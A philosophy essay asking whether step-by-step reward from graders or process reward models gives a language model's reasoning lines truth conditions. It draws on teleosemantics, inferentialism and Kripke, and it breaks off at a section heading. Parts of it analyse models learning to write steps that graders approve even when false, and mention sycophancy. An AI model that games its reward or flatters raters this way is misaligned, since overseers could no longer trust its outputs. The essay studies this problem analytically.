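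A frog flicks its tongue at a passing fly when certain cells in its eye fire, and it does the same for a pellet. In the frog's ancestors, the signal usually coincided with both food and something small, dark and moving, so its function could be to indicate either. Teleosemantic theories disagree about such cases, largely because some base the signal's content on the system that uses it and others on the system that produces it.

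Millikan bases a signal's content on what uses the signal, which she calls the consumer. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past success. The frog's tongue and stomach need food, so a signal set off by a pellet is false. Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), bases content on the producer instead. The eye's function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so the same signal is true even though the pellet isn't food.

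Like success semantics, Papineau takes a belief's truth condition to be the condition under which the resulting action fulfils a desire, but he lets selection determine what the desire is for. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), gives learning the same standing as evolution. He looks for outcomes that a system reliably produces and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised, then asks which correlations or correspondences explain how the system produces them. Of these theories, his fits a trained network most easily.

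In a written solution, the producer is whatever process in the generator writes the line, and the user is whatever goes on to work from it. For "48 × 100 = 4800", the two approaches will probably agree. They come apart over an idle line such as "48 is even". Step labels train the generator to write this only of even numbers, so if we look at the producer, the line may well represent that 48 is even. If we look at the user, it is hard to find any content for the line, because no later line needs it to be true. (People who read the solution might count as users, but the generator's training need not have involved them.)

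Both approaches make content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating a perfect physical double of him. Most teleosemantic theories imply that the double has no beliefs, at least at first, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Generators raise a milder version of the problem. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, a generator trained on steps the PRM preferred had almost the same trace error rate as one trained on whole solutions the ORM preferred. If two such generators wrote the same line, step reward might have helped fix its content in one case but not in the other. A teleosemanticist can accept this, but nobody could detect the difference from the text.

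### Whether feedback can supply a function

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them by interpreting them. The same question applies to language models, which work with vectors (long lists of numbers), and many of which have learned from text alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argue that a model's internal states can be about the world if they carry information about it through some causal chain and a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information. The chain can be long, since the world influences what people write and a model learns from their text, much as most people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books. The clearest case of selection is fine-tuning, further training that rewards a model for helpful, harmless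 and accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so internal states that help produce accurate answers survive this training because of the information they carry.

If a rating for a whole answer can do this, a label for each step ought to do it more precisely. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) also lists selection among five conditions for representation, and argues that the training of language models satisfies it. The paper acknowledges the objection that training rewards a model for predicting text and then for telling people what they want to hear, with no direct pressure towards truth. A grader who checks the arithmetic in a single line presumably applies more of that pressure than someone who rates a whole essay.

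Mathematics makes the information condition awkward. On Fred Dretske's definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, a state carries the information that *p* if and only if, given certain background conditions,

Pr(*p* | state) = 1.

But 48 × 100 is 4800 no matter what state anything is in, so every state carries this information, including the position of the hands on a stopped clock. Some theorists require instead that the state raise the probability of *p*. On that definition, no state carries the information, because the probability is already 1. Looking at quantities that differ between problems, such as how many marbles someone has left, avoids both results.

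Research on the board game Othello shows what a suitable state might be like. Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without describing the rules or the board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank using only the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite such research as evidence that models can encode board positions in ways that affect their moves. They suggest, more tentatively, that training a model to predict moves can select for such states.

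Each line of a solution changes what remains to be done, as each move does in Othello, so a generator might develop states that track the current quantity. This would support premise 1. But Othello-GPT developed its states by learning to predict moves, without any grading, so a generator might not need step labels to develop states with content either.

Finding such a state also doesn't settle what it represents. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that correspondences between a network and the world are too easy to find to ground content by themselves, and that the system must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success. Even then, the better explanation may be a correspondence with something else that has the same structure, such as the text itself. For example, a state that tracks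 which numeral should come next would explain a correct line as well as a state that tracks the quantity, and a grader's label rewards both. The evidence that a state tracks the quantity would be stronger if the state stayed the same when 4800 was written in words or as 4.8 × 10³, and later steps used it in the same way.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects any extension of teleosemantics to language models. A frog goes hungry if its fly detector misfires, whereas training selects a language model for linguistic adequacy. On this view, the model borrows its connection to the world from the human raters. Part of the objection is weaker for arithmetic, because nobody encounters the number 4800 as a frog encounters a fly, and children learn to multiply partly by having a teacher mark their work. But a missed fly harms the frog whether or not anyone notices, while under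 step reward a false line lowers the generator's reward only if the grader or the reward model detects the error.

The opposite worry is that premise 1 attributes content too readily. Wojciech Kryszak raised it in a comment on a blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their view. Engineers tune a PID controller, a standard device for keeping something like a temperature steady, until its internal states guide it to success. Kryszak asks how a fine-tuned language model is different. A defender can accept that it may not be, at least in this respect, because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think that content requires a mind, understanding or consciousness. In this sense of content, a step could have a correctness condition as its content even if the generator did not understand it.

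### Lines that already mean something

The debate about vectors is mainly about internal states, and concerns outputs only insofar as those states help cause them. But a step is a line of English and mathematical notation, and may not need a reward to have content. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) defend a view of this kind in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* A person can refer to the mathematician Peano while knowing almost nothing true about him, because speakers have passed the name along in a chain that leads back to him. The text a model learns from has a similar history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

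Something can have the shape of a sentence without having its meaning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, repeats Putnam's example of an ant whose track on a beach happens to look like an English sentence, though the ant has not used the sentence. Grindrod argues that a language model's outputs are different because they depend on a language that already exists. He finds it implausible that models are sources of mental content, but thinks that what they write can be meaningful.

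One of the two theories Grindrod uses to support this is Millikan's account of language, in which words also have functions. Speakers and hearers keep using a word because doing so benefits both, and the word's function is whatever provides that benefit. So a teleosemanticist can accept premise 1 and still deny that step reward fixes what a step means. The history that matters for "4800" may be centuries of counting and trade, to which a generator's training adds very little.

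On this view, reward can preserve or disturb the meaning of a step, but cannot create it. A teacher who marks a pupil's sums brings the pupil's use of "=" into line with everyone else's, but the sign would mean equality even if the pupil never learned to use it. It is harder to describe how reward could disturb meaning. The generator in Uesato and colleagues' study wrote "there are 2 days in a day", which is false in English. If it always wrote this way, and its later steps worked from such lines successfully, readers might eventually do better to treat its text as a dialect. A defender of the public-language view has to explain when that would happen.

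Tyler Burge's arthritis example suggests an answer. A patient complains of arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so on Burge's account he has said something false about arthritis, not something true about a private ailment. His willingness to accept a doctor's correction matters. A final-answer reward doesn't correct the generator *G*⁺, which writes 4801 for 4800, but training it with human step labels does, and this changes how it uses numerals. If being open to correction helps make a speaker answerable to public meanings, step labels could matter even on the public-language view. They would help hold the generator to an existing standard, which is less than premise 4 claims.

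### Meaning as inference

Robert Brandom, the critic of success semantics, defends an alternative called inferentialism in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On this view, a sentence gets its meaning from what people may infer it from and what they may infer from it. Someone who understands "48 × 100 = 4800" can infer it from "48 × 10 = 480" and can infer "4800 ÷ 100 = 48" from it. Brandom explains reference in terms of such inferences, so the sentence needs no prior link to the number 4800. The view suits a generator, which only moves from some lines to others.

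Human step labels do train some of these inferences. A grader who passes "4800 ÷ 4 = 1200" approves the inference from the earlier lines, and so approves one use of "48 × 100 = 4800". A line's own label therefore covers the inferences that lead to it, and the labels on later lines cover inferences that lead from it. Rollout scores cover only what a completer can derive from a line, not what justifies writing it.

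Even human labels have gaps. When a grader rejects a line, the label does not show which earlier lines were misused in reaching it. A larger gap concerns what follows from false sentences, which is equally part of their meaning. For example, the false sentence "48 × 25 = 960" implies that 96 × 25 is 1920, and someone who could not see this would not fully understand the sentence. Lightman and colleagues' graders stopped at the first error, so their labels include no such inferences. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so training on their labels would discourage the inference.

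For Brandom, inference is also a social practice in which speakers keep score of what others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. A grader does this almost literally. In process supervision, however, the generator writes the steps and a separate PRM scores them. If a speaker must both make claims and keep score of them for its words to have content, rewarding the generator's steps cannot be enough to give them content.

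If inferentialism is right, the content of a line is its place in a whole network of inferences, so the reward for that line could not fix its content by itself. At most, labels on very many lines could fix it together.

### Which system the labels train

Taken literally, premise 2 is false of step labels alone, because a label is only a target for a reward model to predict. In their experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained only the process reward model (PRM) on the labels, so any content the labels fixed was the content of the PRM's score.

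Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss a close parallel in *Making AI Intelligible*. An imaginary program called SmartCredit gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a score of 550. Its programmers trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in old cases. Lucie asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness, and she learns little from a diagram of the network or from watching it calculate. With other training data, the same network might have evaluated political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer partly outside the system, in the causal history of its outputs.

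A PRM's score of 0.9 raises Lucie's question again. The score might mean that the step is correct, that a grader would pass it, or that it resembles lines that graders passed. All three readings stay close to the labels, which is natural if we look at how training shaped the PRM to produce scores. But Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions, and counted a choice as a success if the final answer was right. If a score's content depends on its user's success, a high score might mean that the solution's final answer is right, even though human graders had labelled the steps.

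The steps acquire such a training history only when a trainer uses the scores to change the generator. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training makes step *t* more likely if the following quantity is positive and less likely if it is negative:

*a*ₜ = (*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T) − *b*ₜ.

Here *r*ₜ is the reward for step *t*, *T* is the last step, and *b*ₜ is the expected total reward from step *t* onward, before the generator writes that step. A step therefore gets credit for later rewards as well as its own.

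This is a problem for premise 2. Suppose each correct line earns 1 and each wrong line earns 0. A generator that writes "48 × 100 = 4800" and then "4800 ÷ 4 = 1200" earns 2 from these lines. If it instead writes "48 × 100 = 4801", corrects this to 4800 in the next line and then divides by 4, it also earns 2 (0 + 1 + 1). Training on this total encourages the false line as much as the true one. A trainer can prevent this by crediting each step only with its own reward, or by counting every line after a mistake as wrong.

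Premise 2 is a much better fit for the procedure in which Uesato and colleagues' PRM picked the best of many candidates for each next step. The PRM scored the whole solution so far, but the candidates all continued from the same earlier lines, so differences in their scores came from the candidates themselves. A line survived because of its own score, which is close to natural selection.

If Millikan is right, a step also needs a user, and the generator can supply one. It reads "48 × 100 = 4800" and then divides 4800 by 4, which usually leads to the right answer only if the product is right. Producer and user can be parts of one system, as a frog's eye and tongue are parts of one animal. But a generator does not always use what it writes. The models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on other problems' solutions could still solve short problems, so the steps those models wrote for short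 problems probably had no user inside the model.

Human step labels conflict with how *G*⁺ uses its own steps. Its later steps use "4801" to stand for 4800, but a grader rejects the line because 4801 is the wrong number. Enough training on the labels would remove this code and end the conflict. Until then, premise 1 does not settle whether the line's content comes from how the generator uses it or from the standard the generator is being trained to meet.

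Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the wider question of whether content in systems that combine language models with memory, tools and other components belongs to the base model, a planning module or the whole system. Similarly, when a PRM rejects some of a generator's lines as the generator writes them, the remaining lines are the joint product of two models, so we could attribute the lines' content to the pair. But choosing among outputs is not training, so premise 1 would apply to the pair only if someone had kept or changed the pair because of its past choices.

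### One label for a whole line

A step label applies to a whole line, but most lines have parts with meanings of their own. Cappelen and Dever treat the parts separately, with different accounts of how an AI system's output could contain a name, a predicate, and a claim that applies one to the other. A label makes no such distinctions, and neither does the training based on it. If a step consists of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, then, leaving out the problem and the earlier steps,

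log Pr(*s*ₜ) = log Pr(*w*₁) + log Pr(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + … + log Pr(*w*ₖ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁).

The same *a*ₜ applies to every term in this sum. When a grader rejects "48 × 100 = 4801", training lowers the probability of "48" and "×" in that place along with the probability of the wrong last digit. Only other lines can separate the correct tokens from the wrong digit, because graders also pass lines that begin with "48 × 100 =", and none of those end in "4801".

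Labels on whole lines can therefore teach a generator to use the parts correctly. Whether they fix what the parts refer to is another matter, and Putnam's permutation argument suggests that they do not. Let π be any rearrangement of the numbers, so that each numeral *n* refers to π(*n*), and reinterpret multiplication to match:

*a* ×′ *b* = π(π⁻¹(*a*) × π⁻¹(*b*)).

"48 × 100 = 4800" has the same truth value under this reinterpretation as under the ordinary interpretation. If we reinterpret the other operations in the same way, the same holds for every equation. So even labeling every line, instead of checking only the last, would not rule out the rearrangement.

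Millikan's discussion of honeybees suggests a reply. A returning bee dances to show the others where nectar is, and the angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. A different angle would send the other bees in a different direction, so the angle has its own function, and its meaning doesn't depend only on whether the whole dance led to nectar. Numerals also have separate functions, because later steps do different things with them. But in pure arithmetic, nothing outside the text corresponds to the direction of flight. Word problems are closer to the bee case, since their numerals at least count marbles or days.

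Premise 4 can be true despite this indeterminacy, because it concerns the correctness condition of a whole step. The same equations are true under the ordinary interpretation and the rearranged one, whatever the numerals refer to.

### What premise 3 has to supply

The argument depends most on premise 3, which identifies the rewarded condition with correctness. If step labels rewarded lines for being short, premises 1 and 2 could still be true, but nobody would conclude that the lines had truth conditions.

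A toy described in Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) shows why the identification is difficult. Balls of several sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but for their size, not their colour. Similarly, steps that pass a grader are usually true, follow from earlier lines and are easy to check. They are also approvable, meaning that this grader would pass them. For premise 3 to hold, the labels have to select steps for being correct, and not just for being approvable.

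Even if premise 3 is true, the argument needs one more restriction, because a trainer could also reward a program for each good chess move, and a chess move is not about anything. We can require that both the reward and later steps depend on whether the step matches what it describes. "48 × 100 = 4800" meets this requirement, because dividing the result by 4 gives the right answer only if the product is 4800. "Let's call the numerator x" does not meet it, although it may be a good step.

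With this restriction, the argument implies that when a generator trained on step rewards writes "48 × 100 = 4801", it is wrong by a standard that its own training helped to fix, as well as by ours. The final-answer reward does not provide such a standard. The step is still wrong if a later line corrects the error and the answer comes out as 1200, so a trace error is a misrepresentation even when it doesn't affect the final answer. But the conclusion applies only to generators with the right training history, which excludes those whose trainers check only the final answer.

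## Whether the reward is for correct steps or for approvable ones

In process supervision, the reward for a step depends on the grader's verdict, and the verdict depends on what the grader noticed in the time available. If a grader passes "48 × 100 = 4801" by oversight, the line earns as much as "48 × 100 = 4800" would have earned. With *r* for the reward, *v* for the verdict and *T* for whether the step is true,

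Pr(*r* | *v*, *T*) = Pr(*r* | *v*).

A step's truth affects the reward only through the grader's verdict. A critic can conclude that step labels select for approvable steps rather than correct ones. If so, premise 3 of the argument from reward to content is false, because the condition the labels reward is not correctness.

### A thousand labelled steps

Suppose that graders label 1,000 steps, with these invented results.

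| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| False | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A PRM that perfectly predicted whether each step is true would match 880 + 40 = 920 of the 1,000 labels, while one that perfectly predicted approval would match them all. Training pushes a PRM to match its labels, so training favours predicting approval over predicting truth on the 80 steps where the two differ.

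Whether a PRM can learn this difference depends on why the graders erred. If they erred at random, because they were tired or pressed the wrong key, nothing in the text distinguishes the 20 false steps they approved from the 40 they rejected. The best prediction is then "rejected" for every false step, which is right 40 times out of 60, and "approved" for every true step, which is right 880 times out of 940. That again makes 920 correct predictions, so the best prediction of approval is the same as the judgment of truth. The challenge applies only where graders err in a pattern, for example by approving a division that they expected to see, or by rejecting every step that needs pencil and paper.

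Rewarding approval can also make false steps less common. If training only removed the steps that graders reject, the share of false steps would fall from 6% to 2.2% (20 out of 900). It would fall no further, because the reward does not penalize the remaining 20. Training for approval could push the share back up if false steps that graders approve are easier to write than true ones, as they may be on hard problems.

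### Flies and small dark moving things

Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty for teleosemantics with the frog that snaps at flies. Suppose that in the frog's habitat the flies are exactly the small, dark, moving things. Snapping at either then brings in the same food, so the frog's history does not seem to determine which of them its signal represents. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor distinguishes selecting from selecting *for*. A process that selects fly-catchers also selects catchers of small dark things, if the two are the same objects. But selecting *for* catching flies is not the same as selecting *for* catching small dark things, and the difference shows up in what would have happened if most of the dark things had been pellets.

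Artiga (2011) says in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that many defenders of teleosemantics accept this test and think they can pass it. They argue that the frog's mechanism would not have evolved if dark dots had come with pellets instead of flies, but that frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. On this argument, the signal represents flies because its link with flies is more robust than its link with dots.

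By this test, step labels reward approval rather than correctness. Training would have favoured whichever steps the graders passed, even if those steps were false and the rejected ones true. The frog's case is different, because a frog that fills up on pellets starves, while a generator still gets its full reward when its false steps pass.

However, this test may give every signal the same meaning. Artiga reports Goode and Griffiths's objection that if flies had not improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. By that reasoning, the frog's signal would represent something that improves fitness, and so would every other signal in nature. (Artiga thinks that both the counterfactual argument and this objection misuse Sober's distinction.) Similarly, every reasoning step would mean "this is approvable", and "48 × 100 = 4800" would have the same content as "25 is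 a quarter of 100". The critic could say instead that each line means that a grader would pass that line. But the next line divides 4800 by 4, and what a grader would do has no bearing on whether the division gives the right answer. So the critic may be right about what the reward selects for without having shown what any line means.

Fodor also describes a case that helps the defender of step rewards. Granny breeds zinnias to sell, and the ones that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots. She selects for price, not roots, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so teleosemanticists cannot use this answer for frogs. But the graders in process supervision are in Granny's position. Under their instructions, a good step must state nothing wrong, and they choose with that aim. They may still select for correctness when they pass a false step,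 just as Granny still selects for price when she misjudges a flower.

This answer conflicts with the purpose of teleosemantics, which philosophers developed to explain original intentionality, the kind of content that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that such an explanation is circular if the functions it relies on depend on someone's intentions. A defender who claims only that training helped give the steps a correctness condition can accept the circularity. It is also unclear whose intention counts, since a researcher may want true steps while a paid grader wants labels that pass quality control.

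### What Millikan, Neander and Papineau would count

Millikan bases a signal's content on its consumer, meaning whatever uses the signal. The consumer of "48 × 100 = 4800" is the later working, which depends on the product being 4800. On this view, the line seems to be about the product, not the grader.

But Millikan's theory depends on why the consumer survived. If step labels are the only reward, the generator's habit of dividing the number in the line above survived because graders passed the lines it produced. We can then ask whether those lines, too, passed because they were right or because they looked right. A check on the final answer ends this regress, because 1200 has to match a known answer whether or not graders approve of it. Millikan's reply is therefore more secure when trainers reward the answer as well as the steps.

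Critics have also complained that Millikan's theory makes content too specific. A frog does badly if the fly is infected or a crow is standing nearby, so on her theory the signal ought to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that it could mean this only if the frog's eye were sensitive to signs of infection and crows. The same answer rules out part of the approval reading. A step passes only if the grader's attention lapses in the right places or not at all, but the generator cannot detect the grader's attention, so the step's content cannot include this condition. The generator can, however, detect whether a step is short or looks familiar, so Millikan's answer does not exclude these features, which could also make graders' errors predictable.

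Neander bases a signal's content on what its producer was selected to respond to. On this view, a step cannot represent the grader's verdict, because the verdict comes after the step and so cannot cause it. But a step cannot represent the truth of an equation either, because that truth does not cause anything. The generator responds to the preceding text, such as "48" and "100". Neander offered the theory only for sensory perception, so it may not extend to arithmetic.

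A further condition in Neander's theory is more useful here. When someone sees a chair, the chair affects the brain only through the light that reaches the eye. Yet people see chairs, not light. Neander's explanation is that the visual system was selected to respond to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. The equation at the start of this section holds for any cause that, like the chair, works only through an intermediate one, so it cannot show by itself that the reward is for approvability. Researchers likewise collect verdicts as a means of finding correct steps.

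Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, narrows down functions in another way. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where it appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, so it has still done its job if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. Similarly, if a generator writes a true and clear step and a grader who is rusty in trigonometry rejects it, we would probably say that the generator did its job and the grader did not. This suggests that producing correct steps is the generator's specific function and winning approval is a further one. A critic can reply that approval is the most immediate effect that training acted on.

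Papineau also discusses false representations that are consistent with his theory. Vervet monkeys might give most of their eagle calls in response to clouds, but the calls would still mean "eagle", because the false alarms bring no benefit. A thirsty monkey might set off for a stream that has dried up and find a pool on the way, but its belief would have led to water only by luck, without doing what beliefs of that kind are for. An approved false step is harder to dismiss because it earns the full reward, unlike a false alarm, and its success is not luck if graders pass the same kind of error every time.

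Another option is to accept some indeterminacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bergman's 2021 proposal that the frog's signal is indeterminate in a harmless way, rather like a vague word. This has some appeal for steps, since correctness and approvability agree on 920 of the 1,000 labels. But the disputed steps are not borderline cases, as a person of middling height is for "tall". If a grader would pass "48 × 100 = 4801", the line is plainly both approvable and incorrect.

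### Why graders approve

The graders in the table passed 94% of the correct steps and 33% of the incorrect ones. A good explanation is that they checked the steps and could usually tell which were correct. If another team with different blind spots would pass most of the same steps, the correctness of those steps can explain the agreement, but the first team's approval of them cannot.

Shapiro makes a related point about biology in *Darwin and Disjunction* (published online in 2022). He quotes Fodor's 1990 verdict that adding teleology "doesn't lead to univocal assignments of intentional content", and replies that a state counts as the solution to a selection problem only under particular descriptions. Theories of how animals forage need those descriptions to generalise. Likewise, "correct" supports generalisations about graders that "passed by this team" does not. But correctness explains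 only the 920 labels that fit it. "Looks right to people with half a minute to spare" also applies to more than one team, and it might explain most of the other 80 labels as well.

The challenge also seems to apply to children. A child learns long multiplication by writing lines that a teacher ticks or crosses. If learning from a grader's verdicts were enough to show that a generator learns only what graders approve, it would show the same about the child. But few people would accept that "4800" in an exercise book is correct whenever the teacher would tick it.

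Critics can answer that pupils face other checks. They count marbles, receive the wrong change, find that two methods give different results and have a new teacher the next year. They can also dispute a step marked wrong, and a good teacher will correct a mistaken mark. This is a fair difference, but critics who point to it concede that a learner can be taught through someone's approval and still have correctness as a standard. The important question is then whether anything besides approval keeps the learner's steps correct.

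In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) describes an output as answerable to its subject to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect whether the system produces the output, or whether people accept, correct or withdraw it. A language model can inherit some of this answerability from its training text, because the people who wrote the text had corrected their errors. But it inherits the right constraint only if they corrected those errors against the facts. Text that propagandists revised to please an audience reflects a different standard.

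Reynolds calls it "target mismatch" when a model accurately tracks its raters' approval but people judge its assertions by another standard. The clearest case is sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. Reynolds does not propose a theory of meaning or dispute Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that models trained on human feedback can refer to the world. But target mismatch matters to their argument for that view, because feedback can select states for carrying accurate information only to the extent that raters reward accuracy.

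### When a label turns out to be wrong

A grader may approve a step that people later find to be false. They should then withdraw the label if the standard for labels is truth, but they have no reason to if the standard is approval, because the grader did approve the step.

Lightman and colleagues' graders knew the correct final answer, and in the second phase only about 13% of the solutions reached it, so they usually knew there was a mistake to find. A grader who passed every line of a solution with a wrong answer would have been wrong by a standard that did not depend on anyone's approval. But this check is coarse. A grader could satisfy it by passing the real mistake and rejecting a later line, and it would seldom reveal that a grader had rejected a correct step before the real mistake.

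In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the researchers compared graders' work with their own "gold" labels on 10 to 20 problems. They used the results to remove graders whose work had declined too much in quality and to prepare teaching material on common mistakes. Lightman and colleagues say this material was meant to bring graders closer to the instructions. That is not quite the same as bringing them closer to the truth, because truth is only one of the conditions in the instructions.

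The instructions also let graders rate a step "Great" if it points out an unnoticed mistake in an earlier step. So a step can be mistaken even after it has passed, which would be impossible if passing made it correct. Graders could mark a step "Unsure" when the instructions didn't cover it, and the researchers promised to review such steps and update the instructions.

There is less evidence that anyone withdrew the labels themselves. In describing their data collection, Lightman and colleagues mention removing graders, but not correcting the labels those graders had already given. Uesato and colleagues likewise kept the label for a blank line in their error count. This doesn't mean they treated the annotator's verdict as the standard, because changing only the labels they happened to notice could have biased the count.

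Withdrawal in this sense shows what people mean by "correct", but it changes what a model learns only if someone also changes the label and retrains the model. Lightman and colleagues did something like this to their PRM. Between rounds, they retrained it on graders' labels for wrong-answer solutions that it had scored highly. The graders' labels thus repeatedly overrode the PRM's scores, but were not themselves overridden as systematically.

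### Being right and seeming right

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presents a sceptic who asks what makes it the case that someone means addition by "plus". Imagine that this person has never added numbers as large as 57. All of his or her past answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke calls quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

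The answer to 68 plus 57 should be 125 if the person meant addition and 5 if the person meant quus. The person's past answers are consistent with both. Step labels raise the same problem, since any finite set of labels fits both "correct" and "correct where graders have looked so far, and anything at all elsewhere".

Kripke argues that the person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle the matter, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determined the rule, each systematic mistake would be a correct application of some stranger rule, and there would be no difference between being right and seeming right. Likewise, if "correct" meant "what this grader would pass", the grader could not pass an incorrect step, and it would make no sense for graders to check their work.

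The argument is weaker against the claim that approvability is the *generator's* standard, because a generator can fall short of that standard by writing steps a grader would not pass. But the critic then has two standards, correctness for the grader and approvability for the generator, and needs to explain why the standard the grader is trying to apply is not also the generator's.

Kripke's own solution appeals to a community whose members check one another's answers, although he denies that the majority's answer is correct by definition. Gold labels and reviews give graders a small community of this kind. Millikan replied to Kripke in 1990 that a biological purpose can supply a rule that an animal's dispositions do not. A male hoverfly that turns the wrong way while chasing a female has failed, even if it always turns that way, because the purpose of its ancestors' turning was to catch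 females. Applied to step labels, Millikan's argument again raises the question of what the labels select for.

Graders can also mean more by "correct" than they can detect. Following Kripke and Hilary Putnam, many philosophers hold that "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry, because speakers deferred to whatever hidden nature explained the liquid's familiar properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how some teleosemanticists use this idea to defend their theory. A grader who would change a label on seeing a mathematician's counterexample defers in a similar way, so the grader's "correct" refers to what is mathematically correct, even in cases the grader gets wrong.

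It is less certain that a model trained on the labels inherits this reference. Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit learned from human assessors' scores, yet the bank takes its output to represent Lucie's creditworthiness, not the score an assessor would have given her. If the assessors' scores were about creditworthiness, the program's scores may be too, and a PRM's scores might be about correctness for the same reason. The PRM would still inherit the graders' systematic errors, since its scores can be about correctness without being reliable.

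### Instead of correctness, or besides it

The approval challenge conflates two claims. The first is that graders reward approvability *instead of* correctness, so a step's truth matters only if it affects whether they approve the step. The second is that graders reward approvability *as well as* correctness, so a step must be both true and easy for a grader to confirm.

Under Lightman and colleagues' 30-second rule, a true step is Bad if it takes too much work to check. This supports only the claim that steps are rewarded for being approvable besides being correct. The rule adds a condition that depends on the grader but keeps the separate condition that nothing in the step is wrong, so a false step that looks fine for 30 seconds still breaks the rules.

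Suppose the 60 true steps that the graders in the table rejected were all too hard to check. Then the 60 labels are not mistakes, because the rules required the graders to reject those steps. The three standards would match the labels as follows.

| Standard, applied perfectly | Labels matched |
|---|---|
| Is the step true? | 920 |
| Is the step true and easy to check? | 980 |
| Would these graders pass the step? | 1,000 |

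Most of the gap between truth and approval exists because the rules require more than truth. Only the 20 false steps that passed are evidence that the reward is for approvable steps instead of correct ones, and approving them violated the rules.

The difference would show if graders reviewed their labels. A grader who had marked the unexplained one-line jump to tan 100° + 4 sin 100° = −√3 as Bad could reasonably keep that label after learning that the equation is true, because the step still lacked an explanation. But a grader who had passed "481 is prime" would have to change the label after learning that 481 is 13 × 37. If approvability had replaced correctness, graders could keep both labels.

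Even if the rules require graders to judge steps by correctness, training can still reward steps that graders would approve instead of correct ones, because it uses the labels graders actually gave, which may be wrong. If their errors follow a pattern, a model can learn it.

The claim about "besides" is a smaller problem for the argument from reward to content. It need not imply that "48 × 100 = 4800" comes to mean both that the product is 4800 and that this is easy to check. A teacher who wants answers to be both right and legible does not make legibility part of what the answers say. Later steps rely on the product being 4800, not on its being easy to check. A defender can therefore weaken premise 3 to the claim that correctness is part of the rewarded condition, and is the part on which later steps depend. This works less well for a line that no later step uses, such as "48 is even".

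### What would tell the readings apart

Clean solutions cannot show whether labels select for correct steps or approvable ones, because nearly every step in them is both. Testing this requires steps that are wrong but that a grader would approve, or correct but that a grader would reject. Finding such steps takes a check that does not share the grader's weaknesses.

Reynolds suggests measuring any checker by how often it repeats the generator's error when the generator is wrong and how often it objects to something correct. In the table, the graders passed 20 of the 60 false steps (33%) and rejected 60 of the 940 true ones (6%). If almost no false steps passed, there would be little reason to say that the reward is for approvable steps instead of correct ones. A high pass rate for false steps would matter most if the ones that passed had something in common that a model could learn.

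Researchers could also vary how much time graders have. They could train two copies of a generator on labels for the same steps, one on labels from graders who had 30 seconds and the other on labels from graders who had an hour. If the copy trained on quick labels only wrote shorter and more fully explained steps, that would support "besides". If it also wrote more false steps of the kinds that people miss in 30 seconds, that would support "instead of".

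Even a clear result would leave room for disagreement about content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, a colour-blind species. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the state represents red, and points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would walk straight to it.

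For a generator, the equivalent of the red flag is a problem in which the most convincing next line is false. If training on step labels had taught the generator to write that line, Pietroski's reasoning would suggest that its steps represent what graders find convincing. On Neander's theory, Pietroski is right about the kimu. Millikan instead accepts that the kimu's state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, whatever they do when they see a flag. On her view, the generator's convincing line could still be a false claim about numbers, provided that true lines had made its later steps succeed.

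## How trained models treat steps that look right and are wrong

Several experiments bear on whether step rewards favour correct steps or merely convincing ones. Most use a PRM instead of a person as the grader, so an approvable step is one that the PRM scores highly, whether or not the people who labelled its training data would have approved it. In some experiments, researchers alter written solutions and see how a trained PRM scores them. In others, they train a generator on a PRM's scores and look at what it learns to write.

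### PRMs that pass most wrong steps

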